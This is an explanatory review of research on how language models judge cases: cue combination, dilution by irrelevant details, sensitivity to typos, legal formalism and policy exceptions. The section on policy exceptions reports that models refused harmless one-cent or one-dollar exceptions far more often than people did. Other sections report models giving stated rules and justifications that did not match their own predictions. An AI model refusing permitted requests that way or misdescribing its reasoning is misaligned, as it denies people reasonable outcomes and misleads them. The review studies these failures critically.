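The simplest tests were 20 artificial tasks with two columns. One, known as XOR, is Meehl's pattern with continuous numbers. Its correct label depends on whether the two numbers have the same sign. In others, the labels formed checkerboards, spirals or rings. For each task, Claude received 60 labelled points and classified 400 more on a regular grid. Garnelo and Czarnecki repeated this ten times, with the grid points in a different order each time, and took the majority answer for each point.

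Garnelo and Czarnecki compared Claude's answers with those of 252 versions of conventional methods. The closest match was a Gaussian process, which uses all the examples but gives more weight to those nearby. It agreed with Claude on 91.6 percent of the grid points. A nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new point the label of the closest example, agreed on 91.0 percent. The closest matches for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on the same tasks were also methods based on distance.

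Both methods can handle XOR without finding a rule or being given a product term. The nearest example to a point at (0.6, 0.7) will usually be another point where both numbers are positive, so it will have the right label. Claude's resemblance to these methods suggests that on narrow tables it responds to combinations of cues by judging how similar the cases are.

Judging by distance works well only if there are enough examples nearby. Sixty examples cover a square fairly densely, but with ten yes-or-no cues, most new cases would have no close match among 60 examples.

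### More columns, lower accuracy

Garnelo and Czarnecki also used 19 wider datasets, including 17 well-known public ones that Claude might have memorised. To check, they removed every row of one class from the labelled examples and asked Claude to classify the removed rows. A method that learns only from the examples cannot produce a label it has never seen, so all eight conventional methods scored zero. Claude labelled the removed rows almost perfectly for the iris flower and breast cancer datasets, and got many right for wine and banknotes. The columns had numbers instead of names, so Claude could have recognised these datasets only from their values.

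This probe may flag too many datasets. For a two-class table, the instructions mentioned both class 0 and class 1, so Claude could have guessed that unfamiliar rows belonged to the class missing from the examples. Garnelo and Czarnecki dropped all four datasets, along with four on which the conventional methods did no better than guessing. Dropping a dataset that Claude had not memorised would leave them with less data but would not make Claude look better.

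On the remaining 11, they used random projection to vary the number of columns. Each new column is a randomly weighted sum of all the original columns. For example, a row with the values 3 and 5 becomes 4.1 in a column with weights 0.2 and 0.7, and 3.2 in a column with weights 0.9 and 0.1. Rows that were close together mostly stay close. The procedure can turn 60 columns into four, or two into 64, while keeping much of the information that separates the classes.

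As the number of columns grew, Claude became less accurate, while the eight conventional methods held steady or improved. From about 16 columns upwards, Claude generally did no better than naming the most common class every time. The same happened when Garnelo and Czarnecki expanded the 20 two-column tasks to as many as 64 columns. The extra columns added no information, since every column was a mixture of the same two numbers.

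Other experiments ruled out several simpler explanations. Claude could read wide tables, since it could find and copy the answer when one column contained it, even among 60 others. Rounding the numbers didn't help, and neither did asking for fewer predictions at once. Even when the classes were far enough apart to separate completely, Claude got only about 40 percent of the way from guessing to a perfect score. It also failed on wide versions of a task whose labels came from a plain weighted sum. On tables like these, Claude couldn't combine many columns at all, even by adding.

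On the wider datasets, none of the 252 conventional versions agreed with Claude on more than 64.8 percent of cases. Claude may have been using an unfamiliar method, but random variation would also lower agreement, because Claude ran at a temperature of 1 and no formula can always match answers that change from run to run. When Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced some of each method's predictions with the most common class, doing so more often for wider tables, agreement rose by at most 0.64 points. This rules out one kind of guessing, though they accept that Claude may have been guessing in a more structured way.

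### Rules that Claude stated but did not follow

In a separate run on the 20 two-column tasks, Claude received 160 labelled points and had to return 40 predictions, an explanation in words and its rule as a line of code. Garnelo and Czarnecki plotted each rule's boundary. In six tasks, both the predictions and the rule matched the true pattern. In four, the predictions were largely right but the rule gave a different boundary. In the other ten, neither matched.

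The four mismatches are the most informative, because Claude could not have reached those mostly correct predictions by applying the rule it gave. Someone who sorts cases by resemblance and then has to supply a rule might also give one that doesn't match their judgments. These comparisons rest on qualitative judgments about plots, but they agree with the finding that GPT-5's justifications did not reliably explain its forecasts of rearrest. Researchers have to test whether a language model uses a combination of cues by looking at its forecasts, because its explanations may not describe how it made them.

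### What anonymous numbers leave out

A language model can't connect a column headed "7" with anything in its training text. In Bigan and Dufour's experiments with ten patients, hiding the variable names removed the language models' advantage over conventional methods. Garnelo and Czarnecki removed the names from the start, so their tests measure how well Claude learns a pattern from examples, not whether it can apply one it learned in training.

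With a parole file, the second ability could matter more. A model's training text contains plenty of stories about bad company, so it could connect a sister's offer of a room with the accomplices on her street the first time it saw that combination, without needing 60 labelled prisoners. It could also make the same mistake as the clinicians who relied on a pattern unrelated to the diagnosis, if it learned combinations from fiction that don't hold for real parolees.

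A long file may contain dozens of relevant facts, and it is unclear whether Claude's difficulty with wide tables extends to prose. Adding the structured record to a discharge summary made GPT-5's forecasts of readmission worse, which is consistent with such a difficulty, but that comparison did not vary the number of facts. The tests also covered only one model, used in one way. With tools, Claude could have written a program to fit a nearest-neighbour or additive formula.

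### Fitting an additive formula to a language model

Goldberg's method can answer the question directly, with a language model in place of the psychologist. It needs people whose outcomes are known and whose facts are available both as columns and as prose:

1. Ask the language model for a forecast for each person several times, and average the answers.
2. Fit one additive formula to those forecasts and another to the outcomes.
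3. On people who played no part in the fitting, subtract each formula's prediction from the value it was meant to predict.
4. Check whether the two remainders are correlated.

Suppose a language model gives a prisoner a 42 percent chance of violating parole, while the formula that imitates the model gives 30 percent, leaving a remainder of +12 points. If men with positive remainders violate parole more often than the outcome formula predicts, the language model has found a valid pattern that adding up the cues misses. If they don't, the model's departures from the imitating formula are noise or invalid patterns, and that formula would probably forecast better than the model.

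Goldberg averaged the judgments of 29 people, which only roughly separated their use of patterns from the effects of fatigue and inattention. If a language model judges the same file enough times, the average reflects little besides its systematic responses to something in the file.

Some researchers have already applied parts of this method to language models. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses additive formulas to compare the weights that language models and organisations give to the same cues. *Represented but misread* (2026) calculates every term of the lens model equation, including *C*, for tasks such as judging the authorship of short chat messages and detecting deceptive reviews.

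On the paper's 300 chat messages, a formula based on simple cues predicted authorship moderately well, with a correlation of .40 on messages outside the fitting set. Most of the chat models weighted the cues in the wrong direction, and four of them had *G* values between −.49 and −.61. With the reviews, all the models treated length and detail as signs of honesty, although these had almost no relation to it (a correlation of .03). They ignored first-person pronouns, the most useful single cue.

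A negative *G* reverses Goldberg's advice. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* calls a formula improper if its weights come from something other than the best fit to the outcome, such as intuition or the imitation of a judge. A formula that imitates a judge can improve on the judge only if the judge's weights are roughly right. If a language model treats a sign of danger as a sign of safety, a formula that copies it will make the same mistake more consistently than the model does.

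Anyone who runs the test on parolees or patients will have to avoid mistaking other effects for combinations. If the prose mentions a parolee's sister but the columns don't, the effect of that detail will end up in the remainder, the part of the model's judgments that the additive formula doesn't explain, although it involves no combination. The researcher can prevent this by generating the prose from the columns. A cue whose effect levels off, as age might, will also leave a remainder unless the formula allows for a curve.

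Whether cues seem to interact also depends on the scale of the forecasts. Suppose a man's risk is 10 percent, and each of two cues triples his odds. One cue raises the risk to 25 percent, and both raise it to 50. Adding the two increases in percentage points gives only 40, so the extra 10 points look like an effect of the combination. On a scale of log odds, where tripling the odds always adds the same amount, an additive formula fits exactly.

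The study would also have to be fairly large. If a language model's *C* were .10, close to the values for Goldberg's psychologists, researchers would need almost 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. With the 113 parole hearings, the standard error of *C* would be about .09, nearly as large as the effect.

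## Psychiatric profiles padded with irrelevant details

Combining cues well also means ignoring useless ones, which people find hard. Someone who hears that a student studies 31 hours a week usually predicts high grades. In 1981 the psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley also told people facts that others considered irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept. The predictions moved towards the average, sometimes by a lot. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. It could matter a great deal for language models, because free-text case histories are full of such facts.

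Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked students to predict the grade average of "Robert", who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some students also read that Robert was cheerful, was considered honest by his friends, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. At least 80 percent of a separate group had rated each of these facts as worthless for predicting grades. Students who saw only the study hours predicted averages 0.58 grade points away from the average of 3.0, compared with 0.32 for those who also read the extra facts.

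Other students expected to explain their impressions in a recorded interview, and for them the distance fell from 0.62 to 0.11. They tried hard to use every detail. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability and another took his cheerfulness as superficiality, so both expected worse grades. A third decided that occasional sport meant high energy and better grades. Expecting an interview also made predictions more extreme when the extra facts agreed with the study hours, so caution alone doesn't explain the effect. The pattern was similar when students judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser.

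### What a useless fact should do

Bayes' rule specifies how far a fact should move a forecast:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A fact's likelihood ratio is how common it is among people who have the outcome, divided by how common it is among those who don't. Suppose 30 percent of prisoners with a certain record violate parole, so the odds of a violation are 3 to 7. If prison fights are twice as common among violators as among the others, learning that a prisoner was in a fight doubles his odds to 6 to 7, a probability of 46 percent. If March birthdays are equally common in both groups, their likelihood ratio is 1, and learning that he was born in March leaves the forecast at 46 percent. Another 50 facts with a likelihood ratio of 1 should leave it there too.

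Dilution occurs if someone averages the strength of the evidence instead of multiplying. A fact that doubles the odds, averaged with one that leaves them unchanged, multiplies the odds by only about 1.4 (the square root of 2), which gives a forecast of 38 percent. With nine irrelevant facts beside the fight, the forecast is 31 percent, close to its starting value.

A detail is irrelevant only if its ratio is 1 given everything else in the file. Each of Meehl's two true-or-false questions has a ratio of 1 by itself, yet the two answers together determine the diagnosis. Tetlock and Boettger tried to rule out such combinations by showing the irrelevant facts together to another group, who still saw no value in them. But these were opinions about what predicts grades, and nobody checked them against real students' grades.

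### Why people use useless facts

Nisbett and his colleagues explained that dilution happens because irrelevant details make a person resemble a category less. A man who studies three hours a week fits the picture of a failing student, but he fits it less well if he also plays tennis and keeps plants. Peters and Rothbart support a version of this explanation in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*. They found that the effect depends on how typical the extra details are of the category, and that some details can even reverse it.

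Tetlock and Boettger raised another possibility, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. People normally expect what they are told to be relevant, so participants could reasonably take the mention of Robert's cheerfulness as a hint that it matters, and use it. If so, the effect should disappear for facts that nobody could connect with grades, such as Tetlock and Boettger's example of methane storms on Jupiter.

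In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, Igou and Bless (2005) tested the idea with judgments of a product. The dilution disappeared when they gave people reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied. In *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, Kemmelmeier (2007) reanalysed their data and found at best weak support for that explanation. A reply, *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007), defended the original study and criticised Kemmelmeier's motivational explanation.

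*Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which some of the facts were useless by design. People repeatedly estimated which of two suspects was behind a series of thefts. Some clues named a suspect. Others described the investigation and were equally likely whichever man was guilty. Participants knew these probabilities. A second group solved the same problem with coloured balls from two urns. A third group read the theft story with each useless clue replaced by a message that there was no new information.

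| | Useless clue in a story | Useless ball from an urn | "No new information" in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How often people changed their estimate** | 76% | 64% | 62% |
| **Average size of the change** | 14 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| **People whose estimates fitted a habit of resetting to 50%** | 37% | 22% | 9% |

Many people who read a useless clue in the story returned to exactly 50 percent, even if they had been fairly sure who did it. Because this hardly ever happened with the "no new information" message, the clues themselves must have caused most of the change. Participants who knew the probabilities had little reason to assume that every clue was relevant, so the rules of conversation are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

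A language model could learn a similar habit from its training text. People who write about a patient or a prisoner usually mention a detail for a reason, so the model may give weight to any detail in the prompt.

### Pulled, pushed or scattered

Irrelevant details can spoil forecasts through dilution, but they can also push all forecasts in the same direction, as a gruesome photograph might, or scatter them at random. The table shows invented risk scores for four patients, first from a short profile and then from a padded one under each kind of error.

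| Short profile | Pulled to the middle | Pushed one way | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 30 | 10 |
| 40 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 55 | 70 | 70 |
| 80 | 65 | 90 | 70 |

The average size of the change is ten points in all three cases, but the consequences differ. Pulling scores to the middle keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, though the high scores are too low and the low ones too high. Raising every score by the same amount also keeps the order, but it sends more people to hospital if the cutoff stays the same. A hospital could correct either error by looking up how often past patients with each score went on to need admission. It could not correct the scatter this way, because the scatter has erased the difference between the two patients at highest risk.

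### Coffee, litter and the risk of hospital

In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) padded the profiles of 50 synthetic psychiatric patients. Each profile began with 15 features that they treated as clinically relevant, including diagnosis, a depression score, sleep, alcohol, employment, race and sexual orientation. They then added details in random batches of five, up to a total of 50. These included eye colour, favourite season, a liking for chocolate and a choice between Spotify and Apple Music.

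Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini scored each patient's risk of hospitalisation under four prompts. The neutral prompt asked only for a risk score. A "logical" prompt required formal causal reasoning, with a contribution from each feature and an exact sum. A "human impact" prompt emphasised personal consequences and vulnerability, and a "clinical judgment" prompt told the model to act as an expert. Every combination ran five times, for a total of 44,000 answers.

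For each patient and framing, Panda and colleagues averaged the five scores and measured how far that average was, in either direction, from the average for the unpadded profile. They then tested whether this distance grew with the number of added details. The table gives the p-values. A small p-value means that growth this strong would rarely appear if the number of details made no difference.

| Model | Neutral | Clinical judgment | Human impact | Logical |
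|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini** | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | below 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.183 | 0.001 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | below 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.603 | 0.999 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.057 | 0.954 | 0.005 | 0.673 |

The abstract overstates these results by describing a significant effect "across all models and prompts". The p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05 in ten of the 16 combinations, and below 0.004 in eight. Panda and colleagues adopted the stricter threshold because they were running many tests. GPT-4o mini's scores drifted further from the baseline under every framing, while Gemini's did not clearly do so under any. Claude's odd p-value of 0.999 suggests that the distance shrank as details accumulated, since the stated test was only for growth.

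Framing also mattered, apart from the number of details. On average, scores were furthest from the baseline under the logical prompt and closest under the clinical one. Panda and colleagues suspect this is because the logical prompt included an instruction to put a number on every feature. If so, the effect would resemble the one on students who expected an interview, who also had to account for the details and treated Robert's tennis as meaningful.

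The p-values do not measure how large the shifts were, and ignoring the sign removes their direction. The increase in "absolute mean predicted hospitalization risk" reported in the abstract therefore does not mean that padding made patients seem more likely to need hospital. The table could result from scores being pulled, pushed or scattered. There are some signs of scatter, though. Panda and colleagues report that output varied more with padding, and Claude's scores changed dramatically for some patients and little for others.

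The models' answers vary between identical runs, so they would differ somewhat from the baseline even without padding. If single answers have a standard deviation of about four points, two averages of five answers will differ by about two points on average. The first five details produced the largest jump in every model. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that models are especially sensitive to the first irrelevant information, but part of the jump could be ordinary variation. A second set of runs on the unpadded profiles would have shown how much, and a graph of the signed changes against the original scores could then have separated the three errors. The further growth for GPT-4o mini is more convincing, since ordinary variation should not increase with the number of details unless the details make the answers less stable.

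The models also listed how much each feature had contributed to the score. They often gave trivial details about as much weight as age, and occasionally as much as the diagnosis. Donating blood lowered one score by 0.2 for "engagement in health-promoting activities", and picking up litter lowered another by 0.1. Being bilingual lowered a score by 0.5. A driving licence added 0.5 as a possible barrier to care or independence, though a licence usually helps with both. The same detail could raise one patient's score and lower another's.

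If these weights are accurate, the details had small effects that favoured public-spirited patients and together added scatter to the scores. But Panda and colleagues could not confirm that a listed weight matched a detail's real effect on the score. There is reason to be cautious, because GPT-5's justifications in the parole study did not reliably explain its forecasts. A better test would be to delete the blood donation and run the profile again.

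### Typos and exclamation marks

Unlike padding, some changes to a message add no new facts. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered messages from synthetic cancer cases generated by GPT-4 and real requests for medical advice on Reddit. They inserted typos or extra spaces, changed the capitalisation, swapped or removed the patient's gender, or had a small language model rewrite the message in an uncertain or colourful tone. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, all old by now, then advised on the original and altered versions.

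Gourabathina and colleagues used a control that the psychiatric audit lacked. They ran the unaltered messages again and subtracted the changes in advice that occurred even without alterations. The figures below show the remaining changes, in percentage points, in advice about whether patients should look after themselves at home. The last column covers cases in which a model switched to recommending staying at home although clinicians had judged that the patient needed more care.

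| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly reduced care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Most kinds of alteration therefore led the models to recommend too little care for some patients. Overall agreement with the clinicians hardly changed, so improvements elsewhere must have offset the new errors. This looks like a mixture of a consistent shift and random variation. Gourabathina and colleagues say they aimed to show that answers change, not that they reliably change in one direction.

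Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis on 1,333 cases, mostly in the style of medical exams. Accuracy fell by about seven points after the alterations. The average drop was 7.6 points in long conversations and 7.5 when the model read the written case, although they conclude that conversations amplify the problem.

A doctor might reasonably learn something from a patient's tone, since an unusually frantic message can be a symptom. Extra spaces are weaker evidence. They might accompany poor eyesight or an unfamiliar keyboard, but here a computer program inserted them regardless of the patient's health.

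Human readers could be just as easily swayed. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested similar alterations on four models and 36 medical students. It reports that changes to gender and style affected the models more, while summaries written by a language model affected the students more. The finding on gender and style is weaker than it sounds because it relies on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one. Mutual information can only be high if answers vary from patient to patient. A model that told every patient not to stay at home would score zero, the same as random answers, even though its advice never changed. The models almost never recommended staying at home, so their low scores are partly a product of the measure.

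### How an unrelated sentence can weaken an answer

Researchers can look inside a small model to see where an irrelevant sentence affects it. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and the much older GPT-2 XL. They gave the models incomplete sentences such as "The capital of Germany is", with or without another sentence in front, and recorded the score of the correct next token.

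| Sentence in front | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

At a temperature of 1, lowering the score of "Berlin" by 1.1 cuts its odds to a third of what they were, relative to any token whose score stays the same. The sentence about computers does this without suggesting another capital.

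Part of the cause is in the attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to where the model computes the next one. Each head spreads a fixed total of attention over the tokens. In a small group that Kukreja and colleagues call intrusion heads, the irrelevant sentence drew attention away from the question. As a result, these heads contributed less to "Berlin" and more to words associated with computers. Preventing about ten of them, roughly 1 percent of all heads, from attending to the added text recovered 57 percent of the lost accuracy on four other tasks, and the models could still use helpful context.

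This is somewhat like averaging the evidence, because a fixed total of attention is spread over more material. It differs from the human effect as Tetlock and Boettger understood it, in which people should be able to ignore methane storms on Jupiter when predicting grades. These models could not ignore an equally unrelated sentence about computers.

We don't know whether the same heads affect judgments of patients. The experiments used small models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and questions with one correct answer. A patient's coffee habit is also more relevant to a question about that patient than computers are to a question about Germany. If the same heads do affect these judgments, irrelevant details should lower a model's confidence in whichever answer the relevant facts support. This is the first of the three errors, and the one that the psychiatric audit could easily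 have tested for.

### Whether it helps to say more

More context improves forecasts if its informative facts reduce error by more than the rest increases it. In a group where 30 percent have the outcome, the best single forecast for everyone has an average squared error of 0.21. A new fact that splits the group into halves with risks of 20 and 40 percent lowers the error to 0.20. But if the fact comes with a page of irrelevant detail that scatters the forecasts with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, this adds 0.01 to the error and cancels the gain.

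Evidence from real outcomes is mixed on whether extra details make forecasts worse. GPT-5 beat the parole formula when it had full hearing transcripts, which suggests that the useful material in them outweighed any harm from the rest. But in the ClinicRealm study, adding the structured record to a discharge summary made GPT-5's forecasts of readmission worse, even though the record was informative. In Mallari and colleagues' study of arrests, adding an unrelated photograph made the models more accurate. Vivid details don't always change a forecast either, and other researchers have found that sympathy for a defendant did not affect some models.

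The padding studies can't settle the question, because they have no data on patient outcomes. Gourabathina and colleagues had clinicians' answers to compare with, and the psychiatric audit had only synthetic patients. Panda and colleagues decided which details in the audit were irrelevant. Eye colour is a safe choice, but their list of 50 also includes exercise, relationship status and skipping breakfast, any of which might help predict a psychiatric admission. A model that lowered its risk estimate for someone who exercises could be making a mistake or using a real cue.

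Researchers could assign the details at random instead of relying on their own opinion of which ones are irrelevant. For each patient whose later admissions are on record, they would toss a coin to decide whether to write "born in March" or "born in October" into the profile. The likelihood ratio would then be 1 by construction, as it was for the useless clues in the theft story, and any loss of accuracy would come from the padding. Researchers could use the same patients to measure what a real detail, such as living alone, adds to the forecast.

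Burgess's tally covered the same 21 factors for every man, but a chatbot's user decides what to mention. Someone who asks whether her brother will stay sober may describe his new job and leave out last month's relapse. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that both omissions and confident opinions in the user's message could make answers less accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy held up fairly well when information was missing, but assertive statements easily led it to wrong answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash depended more on the patient's history.

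Selective reporting can bias a forecast even when every reported fact is true and relevant. Suppose half of all prisoners break parole, and that a supportive relative is waiting for 60 percent of those who keep it and 40 percent of those who break it. If a lawyer mentions the relative whenever there is one, prisoners whose relative is mentioned have a 60 percent chance of keeping parole, and the rest have a 40 percent chance. A model that uses the relative correctly but treats the lawyer's silence as no information forecasts 60 percent for the first group and 50 percent for the second. Its forecasts average 55 percent, when the true rate is 50 percent.

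## Sympathetic defendants, genuine exceptions and false ones

In court, a detail can be irrelevant simply because the law excludes it, whereas eye colour is irrelevant to a psychiatric risk score only if it doesn't predict admissions. An appeal judge deciding whether a conviction is legally sound should reach the same answer however likeable the defendant is. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago Law School, have tested whether language models follow the law in such cases.

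### War crimes and a car accident

Their first test came from Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Across four versions of the case, the defendant seemed either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the precedent (an earlier ruling) favoured either upholding or reversing the lower court's decision. Law professors predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rate at which they upheld the lower court differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants.

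Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, which did the opposite. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compared the 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. Like GPT-4o, the students followed the law and disregarded sympathy.

In their second study, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a case that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment, Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). A car accident had happened in Kansas or Nebraska, the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, and the judge had to say whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Some judges had to apply a rule, which ties the answer to a definite fact, as a speed limit does. Others had to apply a standard, which leaves room for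 judgment, as a duty to drive carefully does. The versions of the case also differed in legally irrelevant facts meant to arouse sympathy.

GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard, while the judges reached it 52 percent of the time. Choosing between the two states at random would give 50 percent, and the 95 percent interval for the 61 judges is about 40 to 65 percent. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they accept that a judge applying a standard may be using discretion that the standard allows.

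These results are stronger evidence about the models than about the judges. With only 15 or 16 judges per defendant, the 45-point gap in the war crimes case could plausibly be anything from 15 to 75 points. Klerman and Spamann found no evidence of a sympathy effect among their 61 judges. The judges' indifference to the law has more support. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) found no effect of precedent among 299 judges from seven countries in a similar war crimes appeal. So GPT-4o and GPT-5 seem to follow the law more closely than judges do in these experiments, but it is less certain that judges usually favour sympathetic defendants.

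### Whether a judge should depart from the law

Legal scholars use "formalist" for a judge who applies the rules and disregards everything else. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o less formalist by changing its prompts. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary of the study that Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited, describes two of these prompts. One asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and the other told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts, then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. The January 2025 abstract reported "little success" with such prompts, and by October the revised version reported none.

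Posner and Saran are unsure whether a model that a sad story can't sway makes a good judge, though a parole board might welcome one. In the introduction to *Judge AI*, they point out that GPT-4o behaved like students whom hardly anyone would consider qualified to be judges, and they leave open whether following the law more closely made it a better or worse judge. In its summary, Claude goes further and argues that experienced judges depart from the rules because they know when a rule would give an unjust result, so such departures are part of the job.

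The experiments don't show that the judges' departures were wise. A judge who went easier on a likeable war criminal may have noticed something the law should take into account, or may have just liked him. If 61 judges split almost evenly over which state's law covers a car accident, at least some of them were probably confused. Experience could explain the difference between judges and students, but so could the students' recent practice applying rules to facts in exams.

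According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested in an April 2026 lecture that models turn out formalist because they learn from the "official story" of law, the reasons that judges publish. Those reasons can leave out what moved the judge. Spamann and Klöhn found that their 31 judges never mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons. They wrote instead about legal and policy considerations, including the precedent, which had made no detectable difference to their decisions. A model trained on many such opinions would learn that precedent, rather than character, decides cases. These judges' written reasons were no better a guide to their decisions than GPT-5's unreliable justifications were in the parole study.

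GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy seems at odds with the psychiatric audit, in which models gave weight to irrelevant details in patients' profiles. The difference between the tasks may explain this. Legal materials specify what counts, so a model can follow them and ignore the rest, whereas a request for a risk score leaves the model to judge which details matter.

Neither legal case has an outcome to predict, since nothing that happens later could prove a judge wrong about whether Kansas law applies. These experiments therefore measure how faithfully a model follows rules. They can't show whether ignoring a prisoner's touching story would make a model's forecast of his behaviour more or less accurate, because some touching facts, such as a daughter's weekly visits, might help predict it.

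### A penny over the limit

Following a rule faithfully becomes a fault when the rule's author did not foresee the case. Professor Glotz's broken leg is the standard example for predictions, and company policies often produce similar cases. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) wrote ten scenarios in which a simple policy forbids something that many people would allow. Each scenario had six versions, which broke the policy to different degrees. They gave these to 303 Americans and 13 language models, including OpenAI's o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

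| Case | People who made the exception |
|---|---|
| Buying flour for a friend's cake at one cent over the friend's $10 limit | 92.3% |
| Driving through a red light to reach someone who has fainted | 83.3% |
| Approving benefits for a family one dollar over the income limit | 79.1% |
| Accepting the return of a shirt that arrived torn, when shirts must be in original condition | 72.7% |
| Delivering 0.01 miles outside the delivery area | 59.6% |
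| Delivering 15 miles outside the delivery area | 9.4% |

The models usually refused, however small the violation. DiSorbo and colleagues compared refusal rates across all 60 versions, grouping the models by developer. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60, Claude in 58, Llama in 55 and Gemini in 48. People's refusals fell steadily as the violations got milder, partly because the researchers reordered the versions afterwards by how often people had refused. Their original order correlated .77 with the final one, so severity did matter to people.

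Prompting did little to change this. When DiSorbo and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to weigh the consequences of buying the flour, its response was that the friend might be upset about the extra cent. Under a prompt about virtue, its response described overspending by a cent as a minor breach of integrity. Prompting GPT-4o mini to reason step by step reduced the average gap between its refusal rates and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

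Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights with further examples, worked much better. DiSorbo and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the human participants' answers. Some versions were trained on the yes-or-no answers alone, and others on the answers with explanations. The table gives the average gap from human refusal rates, in percentage points.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
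|---|---|---|
| **No fine-tuning** | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| **Yes-or-no answers** | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| **Answers with explanations** | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| **Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios** | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Explanations were critical, as the abstract describes them, only for GPT-4o, which learned more from 50 answers with explanations than from 303 without. Gemini did slightly better without them. The last row shows that a model trained on, for example, the flour scenario also became more willing to accept torn shirts, so it had learned something broader than one answer. DiSorbo and colleagues tested whether it had simply learned to say yes more often, and rejected that explanation.

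The gap is an odd measure of judgment, however. A model that always did what most people would do would accept every torn shirt, putting it 27.3 points from the human refusal rate. Its average gap over the six cases in the first table would be about 20 points. A model can do better than that only by accepting the torn shirt on some runs and refusing it on others. Scores as low as 15.8 may therefore partly reflect run-to-run variation that resembles the disagreement among the 303 people, although a shop would presumably prefer the same answer every time.

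The standard is also popular opinion. Most people would waive the policy for a family one dollar over the income limit, but no later event shows that they were right, and a benefits office might reasonably disagree. Professor Glotz's leg is a different kind of exception because it makes a prediction false, whereas the family's extra dollar makes a rule pointless. A model could be good at recognising one kind and bad at the other.

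### Exceptions that professions have written down

In *CONTEXTADAPT*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) tested exceptions against a firmer standard than popular opinion. They collected 24 codes and official documents from medicine, law, finance and national security, and wrote 107 scenarios about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality. Most of the scenarios tested a profession's default rule, and 24 tested its exceptions.

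The exception scenarios came in threes, such as these about a solicitor who can't get instructions from a client:

- The client is unconscious in hospital, a filing is due today, and the right action is uncontroversial. The solicitor should file.
- The client has missed two calls, but there is no deadline and nobody has tried email. The solicitor should wait.
- The client has been out of reach for two days, a deadline is near, and last week's instructions now look mistaken. This is close to the boundary.

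Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered each scenario ten times. They rarely got the exceptions wrong. In 3.5 percent of the relevant responses, a model followed the default rule when a valid exception applied, and in 1.3 percent it invoked an exception whose conditions had not been met.

This looks like a great improvement on the refusals over flour and torn shirts. Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 4 Scout was tested in both studies. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi scored its actions as 96.7 percent appropriate overall, but in the study of company policies it had differed significantly from people in every version analysed under the prompt about virtue. A likelier explanation is that the professional exceptions are written down. Training data may include the rule that a solicitor can act to protect a client who can't give instructions, but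 grocery lists don't include exceptions for one cent. The prompts also differed, since Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi told the models to consider any facts and obligations that seemed relevant, while the company scenarios stated a policy and asked for a yes or no.

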